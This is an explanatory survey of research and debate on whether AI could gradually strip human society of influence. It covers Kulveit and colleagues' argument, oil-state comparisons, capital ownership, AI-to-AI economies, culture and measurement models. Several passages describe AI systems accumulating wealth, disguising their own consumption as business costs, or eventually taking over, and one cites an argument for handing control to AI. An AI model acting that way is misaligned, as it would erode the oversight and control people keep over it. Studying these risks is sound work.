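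The case is weaker for public web pages than for private data. Anyone can still download Common Crawl's scans from before 2022, and keeping such data in the training mix already does much to prevent model collapse. But a newcomer cannot get emails, private messages or users' ratings anywhere else, and these are also the data people have most reason to keep private.

Burden and colleagues acknowledge that a central store would be a privacy risk and a target for hackers, who could steal or contaminate the data. The trustee would also have to stay secure and politically independent for decades. Training without copying the data would reduce the risk of theft, but it would not give the people who wrote the messages a say in whether developers use them. Despite its name, the proposed right would belong mainly to developers who want human data, and the people who produced the data would receive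 at most a share of the royalties.

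## Could human society lose influence as AI systems rely more on each other?

Human society could lose influence, mainly if AI systems did most of the work people do now and also controlled their own money and made their own decisions. People would still have property, votes and laws, but researchers disagree about how well these would protect them once nobody needed their work. Critics of the idea think it more likely that a few people would end up with most of the power. Both sides rely mostly on argument, historical comparison and simple models.

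### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people's interests, but they do not do so automatically.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without meaning to, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
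3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If all three systems drift away from people's interests, people may become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

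The second step matters most. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of the country's income for over a century. A state needs people to pay taxes, serve in the army and carry out orders, and any of them can refuse.

AI systems that deal with one another would remove many of these chances to refuse. Suppose one AI system designs kettles, another runs the factory, agents arrange the shipping, and a model writes descriptions for buying agents to read. There would be no workers to go on strike or clerks to question an order. Competition could push companies towards this arrangement, because waiting for human approval slows a company down. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch and Russell's earlier description of the end point, in which automated companies prefer to trade with one another until they form a "production web" with no commercial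 reason to protect people.

People might lose influence and still live well. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to afford necessities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loss of influence is permanent only if people depend on AI and also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

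### Does influence depend on need?

Oil states offer a rough test of whether people lose influence when their work is needed less. A government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, so it should have less reason to give them a say. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this comparison in "The Intelligence Curse", and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises their argument.

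Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) used records going back to 1800 and found no systematic tendency for oil to hold back democracy. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same records and found that the result depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it, and at five times the rate of the larger producers.

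Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Foreign companies took most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By analogy, a government that depended on AI revenue would threaten citizens more than a rich AI industry alone would.

The comparison with oil wealth could overstate or understate the risk from AI. The oil data show whether dictatorships become democracies, not whether democracies decay, and Canada and the United States were both large oil producers in 1960 and stayed democratic. But even an oil-rich dictator needs people to staff the police and the army. If AI took over those jobs too, its effect could be stronger than anything in the oil data.

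In the near term, automation could leave governments short of money rather than free them from relying on taxpayers. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the 27 EU countries, which tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises output and wages but lowers labour's share of income, which worsens government deficits. Governments would then have a reason to tax capital more, which would make them less dependent on workers.

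### Would owning the machines be enough?

The most detailed objections come from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online post to which several of the paper's co-authors replied. It accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems could push those wages down to the cost of their computing, and governments could tax anything above that.

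This would protect people as a group, but many individuals own very little. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell notes that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. The poorer half of the population has about half its wealth in housing, which would gain little from automation. Trammell expects that without a global and highly progressive tax on capital, nearly everything will end up with the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or with their heirs.

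Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that even the owners of capital could lose their position. Europe's landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 200 years, they lost their dominance to people who built factories and railways. New kinds of capital grew faster than land, and investors could not buy a share of every promising new business. Managers also knew far more about a company than its shareholders did. Beren adds that if a little of the new wealth leaks to AI systems each year, the losses compound.

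A simple calculation shows how fast. Suppose people own everything at first, all wealth earns a return of g a year, and AI systems keep a fraction λ of the return on people's wealth. People's share of the total, h, then changes each year as follows:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ × [1 − λg / (1 + g)]

| Fraction that AI systems keep | Years until people own half, at 5% growth | At 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,450 | 300 |
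| 10% | 145 | 30 |
| 50% | 29 | 6 |

A small leak matters little unless growth is very fast. Beren estimates that established owners now capture less than half of new value, which would make the bottom row relevant, but the rest now goes to other people, so the estimate is weak evidence of how much AI systems would keep. If the law never lets them own anything, λ is zero. Taxes can also stop the decline. With 5% growth and a 50% leak, an annual tax of 2% on AI systems' wealth, paid out to people, would hold the human share at about 46%.

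In a reply to the post, Kulveit says that property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them, so more depends on the state. According to another reply, this matters more when people don't work, because someone who loses their savings but can still earn a wage will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. Kulveit also doubts that nominal owners would stay in control. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects money on behalf of the King, who has little say in how the government spends it.

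Beren is less pessimistic than the title suggests. He expects most people to live better during the transition and to keep political power longer than economic power.

### Can the loop close if people are the final buyers?

*Agentic Web* (2025) describes agents that produce datasets and tools for other agents in a self-sustaining "closed-loop" system. However, an agent needs money to buy a dataset, and in most markets today that money ultimately comes from people.

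Suppose people spend $100 million on kettles from AI-run companies. Of every dollar it receives, each company pays a fraction a to other AI-run companies, and the rest leaves the loop as wages, dividends and taxes. Total sales are

$100 million × (1 + a + a² + …) = $100 million / (1 − a)

Suppose AI-run companies sell kettles to people and trade with one another only to supply that business. Their total sales could reach $1 billion, with 90% of that coming from trade among themselves, but all of it would end if people stopped buying kettles. A large volume of trade among AI systems therefore doesn't show that they can do without human customers.

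The loop closes only when a reaches 1 and no money leaves it. This could happen if AI systems kept their earnings and spent them on themselves, or if human owners let their companies reinvest every dollar in more chips and power stations. The discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility that an AI system's own consumption could be mistaken for a business cost. A new data centre looks much the same in the accounts whether it serves customers or only the system that ordered it. Governments could also replace consumers as buyers, for example by ordering weapons and surveillance systems to keep up with rival states.

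*AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents that needed energy to keep running began to produce and exchange resources without any economic instructions. Agents may therefore not need people to tell them to trade. But the researchers built the environment and its opportunities for production, and a real economy made up only of AI systems would also need mines, factories and power plants that ran without people.

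Such a loop would not necessarily enrich anyone outside it, either. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models trade among people and AI agents as a network and finds stable outcomes in which the more powerful agents contribute nothing to the less capable ones. People excluded in this way could in principle keep trading among themselves, as long as they kept enough land and energy to do so.

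### Votes, laws and resistance

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose power but doubts that everyone would. Presidents and the heads of AI companies would still give the orders, and their AI systems, if honest and obedient, would warn them before they lost control. These leaders are also few enough to coordinate with one another. The post estimates that all people losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

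Kulveit replies that a government's AI systems would serve the government as an institution, and that leaders often serve their institutions more than they control them. A co-author adds that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power before their AI takes over. These replies make total disempowerment conceivable, but they don't show that it is as likely as rule by a small elite, and the difference might not matter much to most people.

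Kulveit's example of kings who keep their titles but lose their power also drew a strong objection: one English king was executed, another was deposed, and later ones gave up power after seeing what had happened to the king of France. On that reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that people who discuss the problem keep expecting some other part of society to solve it. If workers lose their income, they say, the state will redistribute wealth. If the state stops listening, democratic culture will correct it, and if culture drifts, perhaps regulation will help. Each answer is reasonable alone, but each relies on a system that also needs people less and less. This is a good reason not to depend on a single safeguard, but it doesn't show that all of them would fail together, because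 the connections between these systems can also help people. Voters now have money and a free press, which help them defend their votes.

One proposal in the post is for a government to tax AI, use the money to give every citizen investments, and let them spend only the returns. This would reduce the burden on the state and give people an income that did not depend on a new political decision each year, although they would still need courts to protect their property.

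In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises all scenarios of gradual decline for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People form movements, change their minds and fight over new technology, yet in these scenarios society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that competitors will displace those who hold back from using AI and that AI-powered policing could make protest ineffective. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth decline less plausible, but he also thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict.

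If people lose influence slowly, they have time to respond, and better AI could help them. Kulveit replies that companies and governments will build that AI, and that weaker systems will already have changed those institutions' goals by then.

### Who shapes culture?

Culture affects what people want as well as what they get. Kulveit and colleagues describe ideas and customs as competing to spread. Until now, all of these needed human minds to survive, which limited the harm they could do, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can create ideas, choose between them and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues draw on *Machine Culture*, a 2023 paper by Brinkmann and colleagues, for the point that AI guides people even when it only assists them, by suggesting phrases and influencing their taste.

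Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, shows how a pattern can pass from a model to people and back into other models. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered later models' training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread in large part because people were fascinated by it.

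Some evidence suggests that people accept AI's contributions. Kulveit and colleagues cite one study which found that using AI in communication affects people's language and relationships, and another in which readers could not tell AI poems from human ones and rated the AI poems higher. The spread of chatbot phrases on the web is weaker evidence, because counts of these phrases include text written by models as well as text by people who have picked them up.

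Models' preference for AI-written text could also change what people write. If agents did most of the choosing, writers would have a reason to tailor their work to models more than to human readers.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that human customers will limit this loss of influence, because people will hold most of the money and will copy those who visibly flourish instead of those who are addicted to AI entertainment. Kulveit objects that this argument treats tastes as fixed, when culture forms them. Anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money can already influence some of the richest people in the world.

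AI could also make culture more balanced. One commenter on the post says that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, a group with 1% of the resources might create material about as engaging as everyone else's, and readers could choose the side they preferred.

### Attempts to model and measure the process

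Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much they spend without supervision, and how much widely read material people still write. No such set of figures exists yet. Developers are spending more on expert data, which suggests that they still need some people, but this doesn't show whether they need people in general.

Some researchers start with the individual. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a person's loss of control from an AI adviser as

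loss = value the person could have secured alone − expected value with the adviser

It measures both by the goals the person had at the start. If a saver could have met 70% of those goals alone but meets 60% after years of following advice, the loss is 10 points. A good adviser would make the loss negative. The danger in the model is that as the adviser gains influence, the person does worse and worse when ignoring its advice. The model leaves out changes in the person's goals, which are people's main worry about culture.

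*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose skill as AI improves, assuming that they need some skill to learn more, need practice, and forget what they do not use. In the model, skill holds up until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then collapses and recovers extremely slowly. Doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of the skill. The threshold comes from the model's equations, so it is a prediction to test, not a safe limit for employers to adopt.

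*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in people's real conversations with Claude. It suggests that people will compete with human–AI teams before they compete with independent agents. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects users' values less well than work done without AI, important work could drift from human values even while people still do part of it. Conversations can reveal signs that AI-assisted work reflects users' values poorly, but showing that society had lost influence would take evidence about markets, laws and institutions.

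### How agents could give people more influence

Most people cannot afford a lawyer, a lobbyist or a professional buyer, but an agent could do some of the work of each. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) expect the largest economic effect of agents to come from easier communication between consumers and businesses. An agent could explain an unusual request to hundreds of small sellers, which few shoppers have time to do, so a seller without an advertising budget might win the order.

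Whether human society loses influence depends on who may deal with whom. Rothschild and colleagues distinguish unscripted dealings, in which agents can discuss anything, from unrestricted ones, in which they can deal with anyone. Better technology makes unscripted dealings possible, but unrestricted ones depend on market rules. If a large platform admits only its own agents, shoppers may have better conversations but no more choice than before.

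Kulveit and colleagues also want faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with automated negotiations. A delegate could read a 900-page bill and tell a tenant which clause affects the rent. People with weaker agents would probably benefit less, as they do in bargaining, unless everyone had access to a good agent.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes making human power the AI's goal. It defines a person's power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and has the AI increase this ability and share it fairly between people and over time. The AI would not need to guess what each person wants. But the proposal does not yet deal with the power that people have over one another, and giving one person more options can leave another with fewer.

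Some people reject the assumption that humans should stay in charge. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that a peaceful handover need not be bad if AI agents deserve a share of the future as much as human children do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more narrowly that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might make better decisions for them. This argument is stronger if people can take the decisions back, because they could then do so if the AI turned out to be less aligned than they had thought.
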